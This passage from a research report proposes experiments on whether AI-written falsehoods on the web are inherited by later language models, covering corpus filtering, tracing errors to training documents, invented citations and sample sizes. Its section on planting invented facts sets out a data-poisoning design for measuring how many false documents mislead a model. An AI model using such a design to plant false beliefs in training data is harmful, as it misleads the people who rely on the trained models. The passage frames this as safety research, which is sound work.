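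Researchers have already run comparisons on this scale for other purposes. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) spent more than 100,000 GPU-hours training over 1,000 models on natural web text, AI-generated text and mixtures of the two. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* covers more than 2,000 models trained on 23 versions of a corpus. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same number of tokens. They varied the rephrasing instructions, the AI model that did the rephrasing, the source dataset, and the dataset mixed in with the rephrased text. These studies compare data that researchers chose or made, and they mostly measure general performance. The closest work in subject is *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* by Russell and colleagues (2026), which studies AI text found on the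 web and is cited in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

The experiment's main weakness is its AI detector. If the detector catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, removing the flagged pages lowers the AI share only from 25% to about 8.6%. Errors that human authors copied from chatbots would also remain, so the experiment would tend to underestimate recirculation. The experiment would also work best in English. One detector in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* caught only 15% of the AI text in a test set of other languages.

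### Following dated falsehoods into later models

A cheaper study would use existing models. Researchers would collect false statements that originated with an AI system and find out when each one first appeared on the web. They would then ask models trained before and after that date about the statement, with search turned off, and compare the answers.

The study needs a comparison group of similar AI falsehoods that nobody published, because repetition can rise or fall for reasons other than inheritance. It could rise because later models make the same mistake independently, as with the invented package names that several models share. It could also fall because newer models are more accurate, even if they inherit some falsehoods. Suppose models repeat 4% of the published falsehoods before publication and 5% afterwards, while the rate for the unpublished ones falls from 4% to 2%. The estimated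 effect of publication is then three percentage points, although the rate for the published falsehoods rose by only one.

The sceptics' case would be much weaker if later models clearly favoured the published falsehoods over the unpublished ones. If both groups changed by the same amount across thousands of statements, that would be good evidence for the sceptics, provided that crawlers had captured the pages.

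As *Frontier models need only one text* points out, a model's stated training cut-off generally covers pretraining but not post-training, so only text published after a model's release is certain to be missing from its training data. The earlier models in the comparison should therefore be ones released before the falsehoods appeared. Downloadable models are the safest choice, because companies withdraw older versions of their chatbots.

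Proving that a falsehood began with an AI system is harder. *Frontier models need only one text* tested whether models could identify the source of AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. Even perfect identification would show only who wrote the page, not where a human author had found the date 1894. Chat logs could show that a chatbot gave that date before any website did, but only the AI companies have those logs, and privacy limits how the companies can use them.

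Invented citations avoid much of this difficulty. When a 2025 paper cites a work that does not exist, an AI system very probably made it up, and the paper's publication date is known. Models also rarely invent the same title twice, so most repetitions would not be coincidences. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 146,932 invented citations from 2025 suggests there are plenty to test. If earlier models reproduced 0.1% of the titles and later models 0.5%, about 2,900 titles would be enough to reliably detect the difference.

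This version would cost little beyond staff time and access to the models. However, most of the invented titles appear in very few papers, so a result for citations might not apply to errors that many websites repeat. In the nearest existing work, Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that began with scanning software.

### Tracing wrong answers to training documents

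Researchers can directly search the training data of a few models, including the OLMo family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training text.

The tool's index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a passage as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passage starting at each point in the answer that also occurs word for word in the training text. It keeps the passages whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by the words they share with the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. For example, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair,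 and the tool found training documents with the same words.

A study of recirculation would run this search on wrong answers. It would separate answers stated in a training document from those with no visible source, then check whether each document was written by AI. The sceptics expect very few errors to come from AI-written documents, even errors about rare facts. Their view would be weakened if a large share of errors did, and their opponents' view would be weakened if the share were near zero.

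Word-for-word matching would miss many sources. The source page might read "was completed in 1894" where the model's output about the bridge reads "opened in 1894". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness when researchers renamed the variables in code. In passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at ranking the true source highly.

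Searching for a short phrase such as "in 1894" causes the opposite problem, because it returns many unrelated pages. Researchers could instead search for documents that mention both the bridge and 1894. Repeating the search with randomly chosen wrong years would show how many such documents to expect by chance.

Liu and colleagues warn that even an exact match does not show that the document caused the answer. Researchers usually estimate causation with *influence functions*, which approximate how a model's output would change if a training example were missing. Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026) also cites earlier work suggesting that influence functions mostly pick up surface features of a text and are poor at finding the documents that state a fact.

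Other tools search for documents with a similar meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its version as a proxy for influence rather than a causal account. Studies disagree about whether sophisticated methods beat a plain keyword search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) suggests that this disagreement is hard to resolve because the tests differ in several ways at once. In its own tests, attribution got worse when several documents stated the same fact or the corpus contained distracting documents.

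Part of the problem is how methods are tested. *TRAK* (2023) describes an early benchmark in which a method succeeds if it retrieves the training texts that express a fact the model has newly learned, but a text can express a fact without being the reason the model learned it.

The strongest check is to delete the suspected sources and retrain the model. Retraining once per page would be far too expensive, but one retraining could test many pages together. Given 1,000 wrong answers with a suspected source, researchers could delete the sources of a random 500. If the model inherited the errors from these sources, it should change its answer more often for those 500 than for the rest.

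Liu and colleagues run the search on one server with 40 terabytes of fast storage, so most of the study's cost would come from the retraining. The study would also need a newer corpus than the ones their tool covered in early 2025, which presumably contain much less AI text than the web does now. Researchers can trace a page in a public corpus back to its origin. When Zhang and colleagues found a nonsense page from the Nepenthes tool in FineWeb, its timestamp matched a Common Crawl capture to the second.

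### Planting invented facts

Researchers could plant harmless invented facts in a training corpus to find out how many false documents it takes to mislead a model. They would write two versions of each fact, such as two opening dates for an imaginary bridge, and randomly choose one to count as correct. The false version would appear in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents and the correct version in 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. All 16 combinations fit into one training run.

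Unlike the poisoning experiments described earlier, this design would separate the number of false documents from their share of the text about a fact.

| False documents | Correct documents | False answers if the share matters | False answers if only the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | Same in the first three rows |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | Same in the first three rows |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% | Same in the first three rows |
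| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | At least as high as with 100 |

The third column assumes that the model has learned the documents and answers in proportion to their frequency. The dilution argument predicts this pattern. The argument would fail if 100 false documents misled the model about as often when there were 1,000 correct documents as when there were none. If the rates matched the table, the poisoning results would be much weaker evidence against dilution.

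The facts with one false document and no correct one would test the other half of the dispute. If models of every size learned nothing from that single document, the sceptics could dismiss most isolated errors like the bridge date. If larger models learned the false claims more often, that defence would weaken as models grew. Repeating the experiment with the same planted documents and four times as much ordinary text would show whether the amount of ordinary text matters.

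With 100 facts for each combination and 250 tokens per document, the planted text would total about 220 million tokens, or 0.8% of a 27-billion-token corpus. Training models with 400 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters four times each would take about 6,400 GPU-hours, or $16,000 at the same assumed price. A university could afford this version, though larger models and longer training would cost more.

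Much of the material for such a test already exists. Sutradhar and Roger produced about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, each with a true counterpart, and kept roughly 200 to 500 documents per fact. These facts concern the real world, so ordinary web text would add an unknown number of correct documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* avoids this by using only fictitious facts, some of them tied to new tokens that no other document contains. Researchers should keep either kind of document off the public web, where crawlers could collect it and recirculate the falsehoods.

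The experiment would measure how readily models absorb errors. Estimating the total harm would also require knowing how many AI falsehoods the web contains.

### Rare facts from old printed sources

A test of inherited errors needs reference answers that AI text cannot have contaminated. Sources printed before 2022 meet this condition almost perfectly because they predate ChatGPT. Researchers could draw facts at random from local histories, engineering reports, court records and regional plant guides, then count how many web pages state each fact correctly and how many state it incorrectly.

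Decisive studies would put the same questions to each new generation of models and keep the questions private so that no developer could train on them. Scoring should separate correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and record which wrong answer each model gave. Questions with fixed answers would miss falsehoods that a model adds to longer text without being asked, so the studies could add a second score for open-ended writing. *It's All Training* used one such measure, the share of correct statements in models' open-ended descriptions.

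A study could compare models' accuracy on facts that have equally few correct pages, where only some of the facts also have a false AI-written page. This would be easier to interpret than changes in accuracy over time, because models improve in other ways. If recirculation matters, models should do worse on the facts with a false page and often repeat its error. The sceptics expect little difference. However, a fact that one chatbot got wrong may also be hard for other models, which could produce the same result. Testing models released before the false page appeared would help to separate the two explanations.

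Printed sources contain mistakes too. Requiring two independent sources for each answer would catch many of them but exclude some of the rarest facts. Most of the cost is labour. At 15 minutes per question, 8,400 questions would take one person 2,100 hours, or a little over a year of work.

### How many questions a test needs

The figure of 8,400 comes from the earlier calculation in which recirculation raised a 2% error rate to 2.65% over many generations. For two models that answer separate sets of questions, the number each needs is

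*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 2% and 2.65%, *n* is about 8,400.

Several well-known benchmarks are too small for this. The table shows the lowest error rate that each could reliably distinguish from 2%, if the questions were independent.

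| Benchmark | Questions | Lowest detectable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.4% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | 3,000 | 3.1% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | 6,000 | 2.8% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | 14,042 | 2.5% |

Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other wrong can reveal a difference. If *d* is the share of such questions, then

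*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If both models are wrong on the same 1.5% of questions, *d* is 1.65% and each needs only about 3,100 questions.

Real models can disagree far more than this. Tian and Rizoiu compared a model trained on false capitals with its truthful counterpart on all 14,042 MMLU questions. The model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 points lower to 0.24 points higher. The width of that interval implies that one model was right and the other wrong on about 11% of the questions. At that level of disagreement, both models would have to answer about 20,000 questions for a study to detect a difference of 0.65 points.

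Asking more questions does not remove the chance differences between training runs. To measure these differences, Tian and Rizoiu trained a second truthful model with a different random seed, which changes the random choices made in training, and counted how often the two models disagreed. If the error rates of otherwise identical models had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a study would need at least four runs of each version, even with unlimited questions.

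Detector errors increase the number of questions needed. In the comparison of models trained with and without AI text, the filtered corpus would still be about 8.6% AI-written, which gives a long-run error rate of about 2.18% instead of 2% in the earlier calculation. Distinguishing 2.18% from 2.65% takes about 17,000 independent questions, twice the original number.

A test of rare facts could be much smaller if the effect on them is larger. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes only about 1,400 independent questions. Researchers should therefore set the number of questions for each group of facts in advance, because a large test made up mostly of well-known facts could still have too few questions about rare ones to detect a problem with them.

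### What can start now

The planted-fact experiment is the easiest to start because researchers control the documents and do not need to identify AI text on the web. Researchers could also run some version of the other studies without help from an AI company.

| Study | Possible now | What needs a company's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training with and without AI text | Models with a few billion parameters on public corpora | The same comparison for a leading commercial model |
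| Dated AI falsehoods | Invented citations and other errors with a clear origin | Ordinary false answers that only chat logs can date |
| Tracing wrong answers | Models with public corpora | Any model with a private corpus |
| Planted facts | Small and medium-sized models | Tests at the size of a leading commercial model |
| Facts from old printed sources | Any model that outsiders can question | Document counts for a private corpus |

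Document counts from public corpora are an uncertain substitute for counts from private ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by document count gave similar results across separately built corpora. But *Frontier models need only one text* found only a weak correlation (0.31) between how often a researcher's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a public corpus and how often Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that person's anonymous reviews. Recognising an author differs from recalling a fact, but outsiders should still be careful about assuming that a fact rare in a public corpus is also rare in a private one.

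AI companies could help without publishing their training data. Given a list of questions from old printed sources, a company could search its corpus and report how many documents state the correct answer, how many state each wrong answer, and how many of those a detector flags as AI text. It could then train a smaller model without the false documents and report which answers change.
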